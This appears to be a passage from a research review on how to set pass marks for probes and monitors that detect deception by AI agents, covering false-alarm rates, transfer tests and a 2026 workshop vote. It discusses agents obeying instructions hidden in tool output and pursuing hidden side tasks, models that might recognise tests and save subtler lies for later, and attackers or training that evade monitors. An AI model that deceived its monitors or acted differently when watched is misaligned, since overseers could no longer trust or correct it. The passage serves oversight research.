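A pass mark must also define what counts as one alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) discusses monitors for AI agents, which can trigger many alarms during one task. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who stops the task at any alarm would find this monitor unusable.

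### Five candidate rules

| Rule | Who proposes or uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report LODO next to cross-validation | Fomin | Sets no pass mark |
| Set a minimum for the worst group | Gao, as an option | Scores on small groups are noisy |
| Measure recall at a low false-positive rate, with the threshold fixed beforehand | Gao | Needs many independent negatives |
| Beat a text-only classifier | Wang and colleagues; Gao | Depends on the quality of the text classifier |
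| Retest after every fine-tune | Duan | Covers changes in the model, not in the data |

Reporting LODO scores next to cross-validation scores is an easy rule to adopt, since a linear probe takes only minutes to refit. The comparison exposes inflated scores but doesn't establish whether a monitor is good enough. A probe that scores 0.75 in cross-validation and 0.74 under LODO is still poor, despite the small gap. Averages can also hide failures. Fomin's probe averaged 81.8% accuracy on held-out datasets but only 42.8% on HarmBench. Fomin warns that a small gap could create a "false sense of security", because LODO doesn't test against attackers who adapt.

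**Requiring a minimum score on the worst group** would have caught the failure on HarmBench. This rule makes most sense for recall, because attackers can choose whichever kind of attack a monitor handles worst. It can also protect a small group of users from having most of their requests blocked. Gao notes that a limit on the overall false-positive rate doesn't limit the rate in any one group, but didn't try to guarantee a limit for each group because several had too few examples.

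When groups are small, the worst score can be mostly noise. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a worst-group rate of 100% means only that a probe blocked all seven harmless examples in one of ten categories. If the true rate were 30% in every category, the worst of the ten would still average 57%. Adding groups can never improve the worst score, so judging a probe by its worst group also penalises researchers who test more thoroughly. Fixing the list of groups and their minimum size in advance would reduce both problems.

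**Recall with a fixed threshold.** In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 57% of positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate and 19% at 1%.

Gao reports a more extreme result for a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each test case consisted of ten attempts. The probe's AUROC on individual attempts was 0.92, but with a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Two related monitors, meant to raise false alarms in 10% of cases, did so in 19% and 20%.

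Fixing a threshold beforehand also takes a lot of data. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false-positive rate is at most α, an operator needs at least

n = log δ / log(1 − α)

independent negative examples, even with the threshold set at the highest score among them. For 95% confidence, that means 59 examples for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few even for a limit of 10%, so the procedure set no threshold at all.

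The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source. Al Zami and colleagues used both the common threshold from Liars' Bench and separate ones based on each dataset's honest answers. A rule about unseen groups should use the common threshold, because nobody can recalibrate a monitor for a kind of lie they haven't seen.

Text-only methods can be hard to beat on unseen kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models prompted to look for lies often beat the team's fine-tuned detectors. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on data from Liars' Bench, starting with the reply text, then adding word probabilities and then hidden layers. Access to one hidden layer was the crucial step, but more access didn't always improve detection of unseen kinds of lie.

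The outcome depends heavily on the choice of text classifier, however. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a text-only judge, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on its prompt, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. A probe that performs only as well as a good text monitor may still be worth having, because it takes far less compute to run.

For some lies, the text contains no evidence. In *Telling FIBS*, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. A text classifier can do no better than chance here, so it is better to compare a probe with asking the model itself. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.91 over eight models, about the same as their most elaborate probe.

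Duan recommends retesting monitors after every fine-tune by default, and running quick spot checks after quantization. For developers with many monitors, Duan also built a predictor of which ones will fail. Checking the 30% it ranked riskiest found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing monitors by simpler methods. Duan intends the predictor to help developers decide which monitors to test first, not to replace the tests.

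Duan also set three limits before the full experiment. A fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, a probe scoring below 0.70 counted as unusable, and only probes that started at 0.75 or higher were included. The contrast between fine-tuning and quantization held for every drop limit from 0.03 to 0.07, so it doesn't depend much on the exact limit. But 0.70 is far too low to be a pass mark. If the scores for each class follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.70 means a recall of about 6% at a 1% false-positive rate. Reaching 95% recall at the same false-positive rate takes an AUROC of 0.9975.

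*Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, the August 2026 transfer test on Apollo's datasets, also recorded a minimum AUROC of 0.94 in advance. This minimum was for checking that the method worked within the role-play dataset, not for judging transfer. The result was 0.9365, and the researcher reported the miss and carried on. That was reasonable for such a small shortfall, but recording a minimum has little effect unless the researcher also decides beforehand what to do if the result misses it.

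Another option is to decide when not to use a probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes a way to move monitors between models using a bank of other probes. The operator uses a moved monitor only if the bank's directions cover enough of the concept. Low coverage is a warning sign, not proof of failure, because a concept outside the bank can still transfer if it correlates with one inside.

### The case that these rules are too strict

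LODO withholds data that a real monitor would be trained on. An operator who knows about jailbreaks, password extraction and hidden instructions will train on all of them, and can add examples of a new attack once it appears. Day to day, performance on familiar groups may therefore matter more than performance on unseen ones. Natarajan and colleagues' suggestion of combining several specialised probes follows the same reasoning. But adding examples only works for threats that people notice quickly. An attack that has to succeed only once can do its damage before there are any examples to add, and lies that nobody discovers never provide any.

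A first filter can also have a much higher false-positive rate than a monitor that acts alone. In the example of a million responses, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate sends about 10,000 responses to a second classifier. If that classifier flags 90% of the lies it receives and 1% of the honest responses, the responses flagged by both include about 86 lies and 100 false alarms. This assumes that the two make independent errors. Kramár and colleagues report that their cascade costs roughly one-fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

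However, a first filter still needs high recall on unseen groups, because the second classifier never receives the lies it passes as honest.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Telling FIBS* that developers should already use probes to monitor any deployment of a potentially risky model. It trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data and tested them on AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-positive rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than a text monitor. Performance was still improving as the training data grew.

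This is strong evidence that probes trained on varied data can transfer to realistic tasks, although Hopkins and colleagues' detectors gained little from combining datasets. The advantage at a fixed false-positive rate is less certain, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data. The text monitors also couldn't see the agent's system prompt, which affects the agent's activations. In a second set of longer tasks, the researchers had to ask the agent specifically about hidden side tasks, because vaguer questions caused false positives. An operator who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect couldn't choose the question as well.

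A monitor that takes little compute is better than none, even if its recall is uncertain, as long as nobody drops another safeguard because of it. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone.

### The case that they are too lax

Researchers choose which groups to test on, and often choose among many probes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes exploring hundreds of detector variants on more than 30 datasets for a competition that Cadenza Labs helped to run. With that many variants, some will do well by luck on almost any set of groups. An outside organiser can reduce this problem by choosing the final test groups and keeping them secret, but still has to guess what future groups will be like.

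Fixed datasets also leave out attackers who adapt. If a probe has a 95% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, someone who makes 100 different attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one past it. If the operator suspends accounts at the first flag, each account has only a 5% chance of success. Protection therefore depends partly on how the operator responds to flags, which transfer scores don't measure. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes didn't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

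The most serious objection is that nobody has been able to collect the lies a highly capable model would tell to hide a harmful goal. Researchers have to use stand-ins, and Cooney and colleagues give several reasons why these may be too easy to detect. Researchers can label a statement as a lie only if they have separate evidence that the model believes otherwise, such as its written reasoning, so the test excludes lies that leave no such evidence. A capable model might also recognise the test, lie obviously during it and save subtler lies for later. And researchers have fewer resources for training models to evade a detector than developers have for training a frontier model.

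Across 31 models, all four of Cooney and colleagues' detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones. But these models lied because of a prompt, and the trend may not hold for lies learned in training. Smith and colleagues consider several proposed workarounds for the lack of good examples and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

Raising the pass mark on existing datasets wouldn't resolve this objection, because even a probe with perfect scores on all of them would be untested on the lies in question. For the strong hope, transfer results can therefore justify rejecting a probe but not accepting one.

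### What researchers agreed on at a 2026 workshop

At a FAR.AI workshop in February 2026, about 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organisations voted on principles for evaluating deception detectors. The table gives some of the results from *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026).

| Principle | Must-have | Nice-to-have | Neither |
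|---|---|---|---|
| Know how easily the method adapts to new model designs | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Document transfer across distributions | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Document the intended balance of false positives and false negatives | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Know the cases where the method fails | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Test on models of different capability | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Document robustness to optimisation pressure | 2 | 5 | 9 |

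The strong vote on transfer was for documenting it, not for requiring a particular score. One group proposed that researchers state where they intend the method to work and what they know about how well it is likely to transfer, and that they study at least two distributions if the method involves training. This is much weaker than any of the rules above that set a pass mark.

Participants disagreed more about false positives. One suggested that stating the intended balance should be required for deployed methods but optional in research papers. This seems sensible, because a researcher exploring a new kind of probe may not know whether a flag will block a response or send it to another classifier.

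Optimisation pressure means training a model against the detector, which could teach it to evade detection. Most voters wanted to drop this requirement because they considered it a separate research question, not because they rejected adversarial tests in general. The group that ranked possible tests gave its highest rating to a game in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team tries to catch it. A different group wanted researchers to report how much pressure a monitor can withstand instead of whether it passes or fails. Simple instructed lies and sycophancy datasets, which many of the transfer tests so far have used, got low ratings for being too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

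Participants also thought that a system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a model, should meet a higher standard than a research paper. Outside researchers don't know how developers would apply such a standard, so they have to guess which results would change a developer's decision. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools*, FAR.AI asks developers which properties of a lie detector matter most for their own training, such as speed, accuracy or the false-positive rate.
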